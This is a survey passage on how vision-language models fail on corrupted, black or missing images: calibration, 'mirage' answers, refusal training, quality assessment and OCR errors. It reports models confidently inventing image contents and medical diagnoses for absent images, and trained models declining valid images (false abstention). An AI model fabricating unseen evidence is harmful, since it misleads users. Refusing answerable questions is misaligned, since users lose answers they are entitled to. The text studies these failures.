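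Many commercial models don't expose their probabilities, so *Know What You do Not Know* (Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro, 2025) used the confidence that models state in their answers. It tested GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus on 78 questions about images corrupted with noise, defocus blur or JPEG compression. On the easy questions, accuracy fell somewhat as the corruption became more severe, while stated confidence stayed fairly stable and always above accuracy. When asked what was on a sheep, GPT-4V correctly answered that it had a tag on its ear, with 95% confidence. With noise added to the image, it answered that there was nothing unusual, again with 95% confidence.

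Expected calibration error measures the mismatch between a model's confidence and its accuracy. It is the average gap between the two across groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by group size. The error rose with corruption severity, most clearly for noise. In *Modality Fault Lines*, damaging text, image and audio together raised it from 5.8 to 10.5 points on average across four models, and the share of wrong answers given with high confidence rose from 17% to 32%. That experiment can't isolate the effect of image damage.

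AUROC measures how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Calibration error doesn't measure this separation. A model that is right 90% of the time and has 90% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help anyone decide which answers to check.

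Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, compared the two signals on 100 food photographs, each with four possible labels. Two small models, Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM, received clean images and six kinds of phone-camera damage at three severities, for 3,800 predictions in all. These are some of the results for Qwen2-VL-2B:

| Images | Accuracy | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, internal confidence |
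|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99% | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Severe motion blur | 93% | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Severe glare | 87% | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Severe low light | 22% | 0.68 | 0.62 |

Average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in every condition. Internal confidence was much better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but several of the AUROC values depend on very few errors. The model made only one mistake on clean images, so the AUROC of 0.92 means only that it had lower confidence in that answer than in 92% of the right ones. The glare result is more informative because it is based on 13 errors. SmolVLM's internal confidence was weaker, with AUROC values from 0.54 to 0.96, and SmolVLM rarely gave a usable confidence number.

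In severe low light, Qwen2-VL's accuracy fell by 77 points, but its stated confidence fell by only 3 and its internal confidence by only 6. Their calibration errors were 0.65 and 0.61. Ferdous also tried temperature scaling, which rescales a model's confidence to fit known results. The scaling was fitted on clean images, where the model was slightly underconfident, so it raised confidence and increased the error in severe low light to 0.76.

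Fog produced a similar failure in a larger study. Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, added simulated fog to 1,000 photographs and asked five models with 2 to 5 billion parameters to identify an object in a marked box. They measured the fog by visibility in metres, based on an estimated depth map, rather than by severity level. Accuracy fell halfway to chance at a visibility of 12 to 16 metres. At about 2 metres it was at chance, but four of the models still had average internal confidence between 0.68 and 0.84 and average stated confidence between 0.61 and 1.00. The fifth had low internal confidence even on clean images. ImageNet-C's fog settings correspond to visibilities of 55 to 110 metres and changed accuracy by less than 5 points, so a test limited to them would have missed the problem.

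In *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026), 24 of 25 models predicted that blur would lower their accuracy on a set of questions, and 23 predicted too large a drop. Yet this expectation evidently does little to lower the confidence they state in individual answers.

### Larger and compressed models

Developers often shrink models by quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits. *Bigger or Cheaper?* (Ferdous, 2026) compared three versions of Qwen2-VL on the same food test, with 5,700 predictions. The figures are averages over 19 conditions.

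| Version | Accuracy | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, internal confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, 16-bit | 90.4% | 0.56 | 0.95 |
| 2B, 4-bit | 88.8% | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| 7B, 4-bit | 93.5% | 0.69 | 0.98 |

Quantizing the 2B model lowered its accuracy by less than two points but made its internal confidence much less useful. The 7B model had the best internal signal even at 4 bits, while its stated confidence remained poor. Calibration error would have wrongly suggested that stated confidence was better, because for the 16-bit model it was 0.011 for stated confidence and 0.053 for internal confidence.

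Under severe low light, the 16-bit 2B model scored 22% in the first Ferdous study and 60% in the second, although both used the same dataset and damage settings. Differences in the prompt or in how the software scored replies may explain the gap, but it leaves the exact size of the failure uncertain.

*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* found that internal confidence was a less useful signal in a newer model. It compared a 4-bit Qwen2.5-VL-7B with the much smaller SmolVLM2-500M on 2,000 open-ended questions and 2,000 captions, all with clean images. On the questions, Qwen's confidence averaged 0.999 but only 55.6% of its answers were right, so its calibration error was 0.443, compared with 0.228 for SmolVLM2. On the captions, Qwen's error was only 0.087, compared with 0.431 for SmolVLM2, which was underconfident. The paper concludes that Qwen's confidence on the questions is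 useless for deciding which answers to accept. However, it did not measure AUROC, and small differences in confidence just below 1 could still rank right answers above wrong ones.

The same paper tested mild Gaussian blur on 100 images that both models had answered correctly. Each model's accuracy fell by 3 points, with a 95% interval from 0 to 7. A 16-bit version of Qwen lost no accuracy, which the paper takes as a sign that quantization increases sensitivity to blur. The way the images were selected undermines this inference. The 4-bit version started at 100% because the test included only images it had answered correctly, so its accuracy could fall but not rise. The 16-bit version was not used to select the images and started at 97%. Both versions scored 97% on the blurred images.

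### When to ask for a better image

Internal confidence is the best-supported of these signals if the model is large enough. Ferdous set a confidence threshold for each 4-bit model so that it would answer on 90% of clean images, then kept that threshold for damaged ones. In severe low light, the 7B model answered 39 of 100 questions, all correctly. Under severe glare, the 2B model, using its own threshold, answered 65 and got about 12 wrong.

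The 7B model would have been right on 80 of the low-light images if it had answered them all, so its caution lost about 41 right answers. Because it gave only 39 answers, the true error rate could also be as high as 7%. The test used food photographs with four possible labels, so a developer whose users ask open-ended questions would need to set and check a threshold on their own images.

If a commercial model hides its probabilities, asking the same question repeatedly and counting the answers may substitute for them. Bench-C tested this with Qwen3-VL-Plus on 100 questions under one corruption and got almost the same RAS from the counts (−0.036) as from the model's actual probabilities (−0.037).

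Low confidence may also mean that the question is hard, in which case a new photograph won't help. A separate check for darkness or blur can help tell a hard question from a poor image, and Ferdous recommends one for severe low light. Another option is to add an answer choice saying that the image is too unclear to decide. In Fauzan and Surya's fog test, the rate at which models chose this answer had risen halfway to 100% at visibilities 1.1 to 1.6 times those at which accuracy had fallen halfway to chance, so the warning came slightly before the failure. When the extra choice was "I don't know" instead, one model's warning came too late.

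## Answers given to blank, noisy or missing images

A multimodal language model will often describe a photograph that failed to upload, arrived completely black or contains only static. In 2023, Leng and colleagues proposed visual contrastive decoding, an early method for reducing such inventions. It uses the fact that adding noise to an image strengthens the influence of the language prior. The model scores each possible next word with the original image and again with a noisy copy, and the method subtracts part of the noisy score. If "refrigerator" stays likely when noise hides most of the kitchen, its score falls relative to words that depend on the clear image. The method needs a usable original, so it can't help when the original is black.

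Unusable input takes at least four forms, and a result for one may not hold for the others. When the image is missing, the language model receives only text. A black image or one of pure noise still produces visual tokens, but they contain no information about the question. A real photograph that is too dark or blurred to determine the answer may still show enough of the scene to suggest one.

### Questions sent without an image

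*MIRAGE* tested models on missing images with Phantom-0, a set of 200 open-ended questions about images that don't exist. There are ten questions in each of 20 categories, including medicine, geography and reading text. One question is what type of fracture is visible in "this chest X-ray". The models received only the question, with no added instructions and no mention that the image was missing.

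In this study, a mirage is an answer that describes the absent image without expressing doubt or acknowledging an assumption. In an ordinary hallucination, the model adds false details to an image it did receive.

Every frontier model tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages on more than 60% of the questions on average. With extra instructions like those commonly used in benchmarks, the rate rose to 90–100% for most models. Some newer versions had higher rates than older ones. The answers included details such as licence plate numbers and expiry dates.

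The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of medical image without providing any image, 200 times for each kind. "Normal" was among the most common results, but diagnoses of disease were more common overall, including heart attacks and melanoma. Someone whose skin photograph failed to upload could therefore receive a cancer diagnosis.

### What benchmark scores look like without images

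Mirages can also be correct. *MIRAGE* compared four models on six benchmarks with and without the images. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy when the images were missing, and they kept the largest share on medical benchmarks.

These percentages include answers a model would get right by guessing. On the four-option questions of MMMU-Pro, Gemini 3 Pro scored 81.0% with images and 44.6% without, so it kept 55% of its accuracy. Guessing would score 25%, and subtracting that from both scores lowers the share it kept to 35%. This is still a large share for a benchmark designed to be hard to answer from text alone.

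On MMMU-Pro without the images, telling GPT-5.1 to guess lowered its accuracy in 23 of 30 subjects, raised it in 5 and made no difference in 2. *MIRAGE* interprets this as evidence that models have two modes, and that they use hidden patterns in the questions when they behave as though they have an image but not when they guess. A simpler possibility is that an instruction to guess makes the model reason less carefully. The comparison also covers only one model. On either explanation, a no-image baseline that asks for a guess can underestimate how much of a benchmark is answerable from text.

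Some benchmarks contain clues that let a model answer questions without seeing the images. A text-only model with 3 billion parameters was trained on questions and answers from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat all the frontier models tested and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. It had trained on more than half a million questions in the same format, so the result is stronger evidence of clues in the benchmark than of how well the other models read X-rays.

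*MIRAGE* proposes a filter called B-Clean, which removes every question that any of the compared models answered correctly without the image. When three models were compared, the filter left 23–26% of the questions in each of three benchmarks. After filtering, GPT-5.1's accuracy on MicroVQA, a set of questions about microscope images, fell from 61.5% to 15.4%.

That drop overstates how much of the original score came from text. With five options per question, three models guessing independently at random would together remove about half the questions. The filter also tends to keep questions on which the language prior leads to a wrong answer, which may be why GPT-5.1 scored below the 20% expected from guessing.

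### Why ordinary training allows mirages

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace mirages to the way models learn. Training rewards a model for giving high probability to the right answer A, given a question Q and an image V. The best model that ignores the image has a higher average loss than the best model that uses it, and the difference is

I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

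H is entropy, so the difference is the amount of uncertainty about the answer that the image removes once the question is known.

Training does little to make a model use the image when the question's wording almost always predicts the answer. Suppose the image always determines the answer to a yes/no question. If both answers are equally common, ignoring the image adds 0.69 to the average loss, measured with natural logarithms. If the wording makes "yes" right 90% of the time, ignoring the image adds 0.33, and at 99% it adds only 0.06.

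This argument fits some datasets better than others. Across the ten domains that Ahmed and colleagues used, the image added between 1 and 77 points of accuracy, so ignoring it would greatly reduce accuracy in some of them.

Their other argument, which applies to all ten, is that ordinary training data contain no questions paired with blank or unrelated images, so the loss doesn't depend on what the model answers in those cases. The model may then respond as if it had received the most typical image for the question. It has plenty of visual knowledge to do this. *Learning to See Before Seeing* (Han, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how even language models trained only on text can write code that draws objects and scenes. This account would also explain the alarming diagnoses, because people tend to collect medical images that show something noteworthy.

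### Training a model to decline

Ahmed and colleagues' remedy, TIDE, has two stages. The first trains the projector to match each question with its own image rather than with four others. The second pairs each question with the correct image, a black image, a wrong image of the same kind and a wrong image from another domain. It trains the language model to answer correctly when given the correct image and to refuse when given any of the other three.

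They applied TIDE to ten models, some with several random seeds, for 15 training runs in all. They defined the mirage rate as the share of black and wrong images that a model treated as valid evidence. GPT-5.5 judged the replies using captions of the images. The mirage rate fell from between 0.450 and 0.882 before training to between 0.029 and 0.181 after it. Comparison with human labels suggests that the judge overcounted mirages.

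The average results for four runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B show where the method works best:

| Image shown | Mirage rate before | Mirage rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.739 | 0.004 |
| Wrong image from another domain | 0.237 | 0.035 |
| Wrong image of the same kind | 0.375 | 0.244 |

The trained model still often answers when it receives, for example, the wrong patient's X-ray. It also declines to answer on more valid images. The share it declines, called false abstention, was 0.026 before training and ranged from 0.035 to 0.250 across the four runs. In one run of InternVL3-8B, it reached 0.443. The runs with the lowest mirage rates generally had the most false abstention, but developers can adjust this balance after training. Making refusals less likely in one Qwen run cut false abstention from 0.292 to 0.100, with a mirage rate of 0.103.

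Most of the benefit comes from the refusal examples. The first stage alone raised Qwen's mirage rate from 0.450 to 0.726. In separate tests of the second stage, training only on valid images raised the rate from 0.447 to 0.964. Adding black images eliminated mirages on black images, but the rate on wrong images was still 0.916. Training the model to refuse unanswerable questions about valid images left an overall rate of 0.773. A model that has learned to reject one kind of unusable input may therefore still accept another.

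A high refusal rate does not prove that a model has detected missing evidence. In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) asked three models 900 questions about undamaged images that lacked the evidence needed to answer them. An instruction to refuse when the image lacked evidence raised refusals by 19 to 45 points. A vaguer instruction, which told models to refuse requests that "should not be answered" and didn't mention evidence, raised them by 18 to 41 points.

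Supervised fine-tuning raised refusals to between 88% and 95% without any added instruction. But in the worst case, 31% of the replies combined refusal language with an attempted answer. A program that counts any apology as a refusal would misclassify these mixed replies.

### Checking the image before releasing an answer

Developers can also check whether the image fits the question without changing the model. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models with equal numbers of correct images, wrong images of the same kind, wrong images from other domains and black images. They label the black images "Blank/Noise", but none contain noise, so the results don't show how models handle images of pure noise.

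Their models include some that are newer than those in *MIRAGE*. The published mirage rates are shares of all inputs and cannot exceed 75%, so the table gives them as shares of the black and wrong images instead. For the middle column, the prompt also asked the model to classify the image as related, unrelated or blank.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Asked to classify the image | Full detector |
|---|---|---|---|
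| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 15% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97% | 24% | 9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 92% | 16% | 9% |

Miah and colleagues supplied some image with every question, so their test does not replicate Phantom-0. Their rates for the ordinary prompt are probably too high, because the judge checked only whether a reply expressed uncertainty and could count an accurate description of a wrong image as a mirage. Ahmed and colleagues' judge did not count such descriptions as mirages. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's rate was 45% in their test and 98% in Miah and colleagues', although differences in the prompts may also have contributed. The results may not hold for models that Anthropic and OpenAI have released since.

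The middle column shows that strong models can often identify an unsuitable image when asked, even if they don't mention the problem otherwise, but weaker models often can't. BLIP-2 accepted every black image and every wrong image, even when prompted for a classification.

At each layer of a separate CLIP encoder, the detector compares the question's vector with the vectors of the image patches and averages the ten closest matches. For a relevant image, the match should strengthen in the later layers. The detector combines this pattern with CLIP's final similarity score and uses simple pixel statistics to detect black images.

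Without the multimodal model, these checks let through 10% of unsuitable images and classified 83.5% of all inputs correctly. Most of the benefit comes from the final similarity score, since a classifier that used it alone let through about the same share and was 82.1% accurate. The full detector also uses the multimodal model's own classification, so it can stop an answer from reaching the user but can't stop the model from generating it.

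Ahmed and colleagues compared TIDE with a similar check based on SigLIP. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, both had a mirage rate of 0.060, and the SigLIP check had slightly less false abstention. But the TIDE-trained model answered 45% of questions about valid images correctly, compared with 38% for the original model with the SigLIP check and 55% for the original model alone. The check can only discard answers, so when it rejects a valid image, it also discards any correct answer the model would have given.

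Checking relevance is also unsuitable for many corrupted images. A blurred receipt is still relevant to a question about its total, so a detector may accept it, and the model could then invent the text. Even with undamaged images, Miah and colleagues' relevance score was no better than chance at distinguishing the correct chest X-ray from another in ReXVQA.

### Signs of a mirage inside the model

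A model can receive a suitable image and still answer without using it. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in the internal activations of Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B. They labelled a response mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words after they removed the image, and non-mirage-like if it instead expressed uncertainty or declined to answer.

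They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the label from the activations recorded with the image present. To keep the probes from relying on the question's topic, they paired paraphrases of the same question that had produced opposite labels.

The basic linear probes were right 72–75% of the time on radiology questions, compared with 50% for guessing, and 57–68% of the time on two other benchmarks. Probes that used the difference between activations with and without the image reached 97% on the radiology questions, but this is less impressive than it looks because the label depends on how similar the responses are with and without the image.

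Another weakness of the labels is that they count an answer as a mirage if the model gives it both with and without the image, even when the image confirmed what the model would have guessed.

Ben-Levi and colleagues hypothesize, from correlational evidence, that some mirages come from clues in the text and others from a false image that the model represents internally. They base this on the radiology questions, where the probes worked best. On average, the wording of these questions made the right answer less likely in Ovis than the prompt "What is the answer?" did, so text clues alone seem a poor explanation for the mirages on those questions. If they are right, rewriting benchmark questions to remove clues would prevent only some mirages.

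### Inventions as the image gets worse

Two studies damaged images in increasing steps and measured hallucination at each step. Tests with black or missing images don't show how far a real photograph must deteriorate before a model starts to hallucinate.

Sarker, Sultan and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Mitigation for Large Vision-Language Models via Implicit Feature Stabilization*, found that as damage to the images increased, LLaVA-1.6 hallucinated more and its vectors for differently damaged copies of the same image varied more. Training the model to keep these vectors stable reduced both effects, which suggests that unstable vectors contribute to hallucination. However, the same stage of training also steered the model's text away from hallucinated captions, which may explain part of the reduction in hallucination.

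*Semantic Misalignment in Vision-Language Models under Perceptual Degradation* (Cheng and Li, 2026) found a less regular pattern in Qwen2-VL's descriptions of street scenes. The table gives the average share of the object types the model named that were not in the scene.

| Damage | None | Mild | Middle | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low light with noise | 12% | 10% | 11% | 15% |
| Motion blur | 12% | 12% | 20% | 17% |
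| Part of the view blocked | 12% | 8% | 7% | 9% |

Motion blur made little difference to how often the model invented content until the middle level, and the rate then fell slightly. The model did not become more reliable, however, because it left out safety-critical objects more often. It failed to mention at least one in 72% of undamaged images, 76% of images with mid-level blur and 86% of those with severe blur.

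The scoring partly explains the low rates for blocked views. Cheng and Li compared each description with the objects in the original scene, so a model that guessed a car was behind the black rectangle got credit if the original photograph contained one.

The omission rates are all multiples of 2%, which suggests that each condition had about 50 images. That is too few to establish the shape of a curve from changes of a few percentage points. The LLaVA result supports the claim that hallucination increases with image damage, but neither study establishes a severity at which it rises sharply, and Cheng and Li's three severity levels would be too few to locate one.

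Mild damage to an image may also make a model less likely to decline to answer. Zhu, Duan and colleagues (2025) found in *MoHoBench* that 28 models refused an average of only 21.3% of questions that could not be answered from the image. In further tests on five models, adding noise to the images generally lowered the refusal rate, while changing the contrast raised it for some models and lowered it for others.

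Zhu and colleagues suggest that the patterns still visible through noise lead the model to answer as if it understood the image, whereas a blank image makes refusal more likely. This is consistent with other studies, which found that models were overconfident on partly readable images. But many of the questions Zhu and colleagues used were unanswerable for reasons unrelated to image quality, for example because they asked for a philosophical judgement, so noise may have changed how the models respond to questions in general.

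TIDE's training may help with degraded photographs, even though its refusal examples used only black and wrong images. As Ahmed and colleagues blurred valid images more heavily, the share on which their trained Qwen model declined to answer rose from 29% with no blur to 63%. These refusals are hard to rely on, however, because the model declined so often on valid images that weren't blurred.

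## Whether models notice and report poor image quality

Users need to know when a photograph is too blurred so that they can take another. Researchers test some of the relevant skills by asking a model directly about image quality, such as what type of damage an image has, how strong it is, or how people would rate the image. To test whether a model will say unprompted that an image is too poor to answer from, they ask about something else, such as whether a scan shows a tumour, and count how often the model mentions the damage.

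### Naming and grading the damage

Udandarao, Burg and colleagues (2024) ran an early broad test of whether models can name how a picture has been altered, in *Visual Data-Type Understanding Does Not Emerge From Scaling Vision-Language Models*. They made 27 kinds of animal pictures, including blurred, noisy, rotated and cartoon versions, and had 39 models match each picture to a description of its kind. They scored the models by informedness, which for blur is the share of blurred pictures that a model calls blurred minus the share of other pictures that it also calls blurred. A model that calls everything blurred therefore scores 0. The models did reasonably well on cartoons and sketches but poorly on rotation and noise. Scores rose so slowly with model size that, on the fitted trend, a model would need more than a trillion parameters to average 0.7.

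*DistortBench* (Goyal, 2026) tested 18 models on 13,500 four-choice questions covering 27 distortions at five severities. The best model got 61.9% right, compared with 60.2% for the average person and 65.7% for a majority vote among people. Goyal treats the best model's score as a major weakness, but many of these distortions are evidently hard for anyone to identify without the original image. Larger models again were not reliably better, and most models did worse in the versions that reason at length.

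Models built to rate image quality can be very bad at naming what is wrong. *Investigate the Low-level Visual Perception in Vision-Language based Image Quality Assessment* (2025) found that some of them identified the type of distortion only 9.05% of the time. Training on labelled damage makes a large difference. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Q-Insight*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 7,000 images with human quality ratings and 7,000 with labels for the type and level of damage. These are its results on 1,000 test images from the same source as the damage labels:

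| Damage | Type right | Type and level both right |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 100% | 60% |
| Blur | 98% | 44% |
| JPEG compression | 100% | 55% |
| Darkening | 90% | 32% |
| None | 76% | not applicable |

The model almost always named the kind of damage correctly, but it had only four kinds to choose from. It was much less accurate at grading the damage, although the scoring counts an answer one level off as completely wrong. It also reported damage in 24% of undamaged images, so an app that requested a new photo after every such report would reject about a quarter of good photos.

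### Turning a judgement into a score

Image-quality datasets use the average of many people's ratings as the correct score for each image. A multimodal language model produces words, so researchers need a way to get a number from it. Q-Bench, a 2023 benchmark that did much to start this line of work, compared the probabilities a model gave to "good" and "poor". Q-Align, from the same year, used five words from "excellent" (5 points) to "bad" (1 point) and weighted each word's points by its probability. If a model gives "excellent" a probability of 0.1, "good" 0.5, "fair" 0.3 and "poor" 0.1, the score is 0.5 + 2.0 + 0.9 + 0.2 = 3.6.

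Many newer models write out their reasoning and then give a number. *VisualQuality-R1* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) prompts its model to reason first and then give a rating between 1 and 5.

Researchers usually check whether the scores put images in the same order as people do, using Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of images, and d is the difference between an image's rank by human rating and its rank by model score. This form assumes no ties. Suppose people rate five photographs 4.6, 3.9, 3.1, 2.2 and 1.5, and a model gives them 4.1, 4.3, 3.0, 2.8 and 2.9. The model has swapped the best two and the worst two, so Σd² is 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Identical orders give 1, and unrelated orders give about 0. Subtracting a point from every model score would leave ρ unchanged, so a developer can't tell from a high correlation which score should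 trigger a request for a better photograph.

### Assessors trained with reinforcement learning

Q-Insight and VisualQuality-R1 learn from rewards. The model writes several answers about each image, and training makes the better ones more likely. The size of the push depends on how an answer's reward r compares with the others for the same image:

advantage = (r − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

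Q-Insight gives a rating a reward of 1 if it is within 0.35 of the human average and 0 otherwise. If two of eight answers are close enough, those two each get an advantage of about +1.7 and the other six each get about −0.6.

VisualQuality-R1 learns from comparisons instead, so it doesn't have to reconcile the rating scales of different datasets. It converts the gap between two images' scores into a probability that one looks better, allowing for how much the model's scores vary. If one score for image A is 3.5, the average for image B is 3.0 and the combined standard deviation is 0.5, the probability that A looks better is 84%. The reward is the square root of the probability given to the image people preferred, so it is 0.92 if they preferred A and 0.40 if they preferred B.

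Wu and colleagues trained several image-quality assessors on one set of artificially damaged images and tested them on eight other collections. VisualQuality-R1 had an average rank correlation of 0.777 and Q-Insight 0.766. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model both started from, reached 0.708 without training on quality ratings, while the best conventional neural network in the comparison reached 0.598. Much of the ability to rank images by quality was therefore present before the specialised training.

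Learning to name damage also improved Q-Insight's ratings. Adding damage labels to training that had used only ratings raised its average correlation across seven image collections from 0.739 to 0.783. On CSIQ, a set of artificially damaged images, the correlation rose from 0.640 to 0.824.

*MR-IQA-2* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a more recent comparison, probably understates Q-Insight's performance. It lists Q-Insight at 0.791 over six collections, behind newer models at up to 0.819. But almost all of the individual scores it lists for Q-Insight match those of the version trained on ratings alone. The full version's published results on the same six collections average 0.835, although it was trained on extra data.

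### Whether the stated reasons are right

A photographer can't tell from a rating alone what to fix. Several recent projects therefore try to link the judgement to visible evidence. *Q-DeepSight* (2026) alternates between reasoning and using tools to gather more detail from the image, *VGIQA* (2026) adds rewards for visual grounding, and the benchmark in *UniPercept* (2025) includes questions about where a distortion is.

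MR-IQA-2 tests a model's reasons for its quality ratings by acting on them. An image editor changes the photograph as the reasons suggest, and a judge model rates it before and after. Training on human ratings alone improved the tested model's ratings but apparently not its reasons. Its average rank correlation rose from 0.645 to 0.815, but edits based on its reasons lowered the judge's rating by 0.26 points on average, compared with 0.14 for the untrained model.

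When Li and colleagues added a separate reward for useful reasons, the edits raised the judge's rating by 1.08 points. The same judge had supplied the training reward, which weakens the gain as evidence of accurate diagnosis. The gains were smaller but still positive with a different editor and judge. In one variant of the training, the model learned to recommend essentially the same edit for every image, and its gain was larger, at 1.44 points.

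### Rating medical images on request

A poor scan can hide a disease or imitate one, so automatic quality checks matter to hospitals. In *Assessing VLM Reliability for Medical Image Quality Evaluation Under Corruption and Bias*, Ouaari, Vorwalder and Pfeifer (2026) had 16 open models rate clean and corrupted medical images from 1 to 5. Pixelation lowered the average rating by 20.6%, while brightness changes lowered it by only 0.8%. The study has no human ratings for comparison, so it is unclear whether the models missed the brightness changes or the changes did little harm.

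Higher ratings for damaged images are clearer errors. Impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values, raised InternVL-14B's ratings of one set of mammograms by 31%. Ouaari and colleagues suggest that models may mistake noise for medically relevant features such as calcium deposits. Average ratings of clean images also ranged from 1.5 for a LLaVA model to 4.0 for the medical model MedGemma-27B, so a cut-off that works for one model could reject nearly every image rated by another.

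Ratings also changed with the text of the prompt. Adding that a clean image came from a world-class institution raised the average rating by 17%, and adding that it came from an old device lowered it by 15%, about 70% of the effect of pixelation. The image was the same in each case, though an old device is a reason to expect a worse one. InternVL-8B's ratings of one set of mammograms rose by an average of 96% across all the added sentences, including the unflattering ones, so the presence of an extra sentence may have mattered more for that model than its content.

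### Mentioning damage without a request

Cheng, Ong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the robustness of vision-language models to medical image artefacts*, asked models about disease and recorded whether the models mentioned image quality without being asked. They used 200 images of each of three kinds, half of them showing disease, and added artefacts (image faults). Weak artefacts left the image readable, while strong ones were meant to make a diagnosis impossible.

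| Measure | Brain MRI | Retinal scans (OCT) | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on original images | 64.5% | 60.2% | 60.4% |
| Relative change with weak artefacts | −3.3% | −9.1% | −10.5% |
| Share of images with strong artefacts that models flagged | 19.4% | 12.8% | 11.5% |

More than 80% of the replies to severely damaged images did not mention the damage. For images with weak artefacts, Cheng and colleagues measured accuracy rather than whether models reported the artefacts, and they counted a warning about image quality as a wrong answer. Some of the drop in accuracy may therefore come from reasonable warnings.

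Flagging rates depended heavily on the type of artefact. The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 94.5% of MRI scans with strong noise but none with strong rotation. A rotated scan keeps most of its content and probably still allows diagnosis, so including rotation probably makes the average flagging rates look worse than they should.

The answer format also mattered. The October 2024 version flagged 62.9% of one set of severely damaged MRI scans when it could answer freely, but 5.1% when the prompt allowed only a category such as "normal" or "diseased". (The paper describes the damage as noise in one passage and motion in another.) The low rate under the strict prompt doesn't show that the model failed to detect the damage, because the prompt didn't allow the model to report it. Most of these models date from 2024, so newer ones may flag more, but an application that accepts only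 a one-word diagnosis would still suppress the warning.

### Whether recognising damage goes with resisting it

A model that recognises blur could in principle allow for it when answering. Robust-R1 is based on this idea and reasons about the damage before it answers. Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, say Udandarao's study showed a strong correlation between recognising a type of damage and being robust to it. But the study's main finding is that models which are very good at recognising content are often poor at identifying simple changes such as noise and rotation. Robustness may therefore not depend on being able to name the damage.

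Results for individual corruptions also suggest that the link between identifying a corruption and classifying the object correctly is weak. The OpenCLIP encoder tested by Adachi and colleagues identified motion blur 76% of the time but classified only 19% of motion-blurred images correctly. For brightness changes, the figures were 3% and 55%. Across all 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between the two rates is 0.21, which is too low to distinguish from zero with so few points. This doesn't rule out a link, because heavy corruption can be easy to identify and still hide the object.

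MedGemma's results on real retinal photographs show the same pattern. It flagged 78% of ungradable images, the highest rate of any model tested, but it also had the largest relative loss of accuracy on mildly damaged images (41%). Again, some of that loss could come from warnings that were counted as errors.

Comparisons between models are hard to interpret because a generally better model may both recognise damage and answer accurately despite it, without one ability causing the other. A stronger test would be to train a model only to recognise damage and then check whether its answers about damaged images improve. Q-Insight's training on damage labels is close to this test, but the reported gains are in quality ratings, not in answers about what the images show.

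Even if a model reports image damage accurately, it may not take that damage into account when answering other questions. Miah and colleagues' tests with black and wrong images showed that a model may recognise an unsuitable image when asked about it, but still answer as if the image were valid when not asked. Models can also be inconsistent within a single reply. When Cheng and colleagues asked MedGemma to reason step by step about chest X-rays, its conclusion contradicted its reasoning in 20% of replies about the original images and 43% of those about images with weak motion artefacts. Developers who want to rely on self-report therefore need to ask about both quality and content for the same images, and check whether the model answers more cautiously when it rates an image as poor.

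## Reading text in photographed, scanned and compressed documents

Small visual errors matter more in text than in most other parts of an image. A dog with a blurred outline is still recognisable, but a 6 that loses one stroke can become a 0, and the rest of the page may not show which digit was right. In an example from *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026), GLM-OCR transcribed a shipping document's total of USD 426,370.00 as 420,370.00, although the image was undamaged. The page also gave the amount in words, which GLM-OCR copied correctly.

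The language model can often restore a smudged word from the sentence around it, and its errors are usually still plausible words. FireRed-OCR copied "payment.completed", a program's event name, correctly from a clean page but produced "payment.completes" from a digitally damaged copy. The error looks fine but could break any software that relies on the name.

GLM-OCR and FireRed-OCR are document parsers, models specialised in optical character recognition (OCR), which here means turning an image of a page into text with its tables and formulas. General multimodal language models can also do this.

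### Edit distance

The usual measure of a transcription is edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. Researchers normalise it by length:

normalised edit distance = edit distance ÷ length of the longer text

If a model transcribes "Total 4815" as "Total 4816", it gets one of ten characters wrong, for a character error rate of 0.1. On a page of 2,000 characters, the same mistake adds only 0.0005 to the rate, so a transcript with the wrong total can still score almost perfectly.

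Tables and formulas need their own measures. TEDS compares the rows, columns and contents of the model's table with those of the correct table. CDM compares the characters in the model's formula with those in the correct formula after both are rendered as images. Several benchmarks average these two measures with text accuracy to give a score out of 100.

### Simulated damage

OCR-Robust, the June 2026 benchmark in *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?*, asks questions that require both reading and reasoning. Cheng and colleagues collected 812 of them, 482 about documents, receipts, handwriting and other mostly textual images and 330 about charts, tables and geometry diagrams. They tested 18 systems under glass blur, motion blur, elastic distortion, snow and colour shift, each at three severities. Their measures are

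average retention = mean over the 15 conditions of min(corrupted accuracy ÷ clean accuracy, 1)

worst-case retention = lowest corrupted accuracy ÷ clean accuracy

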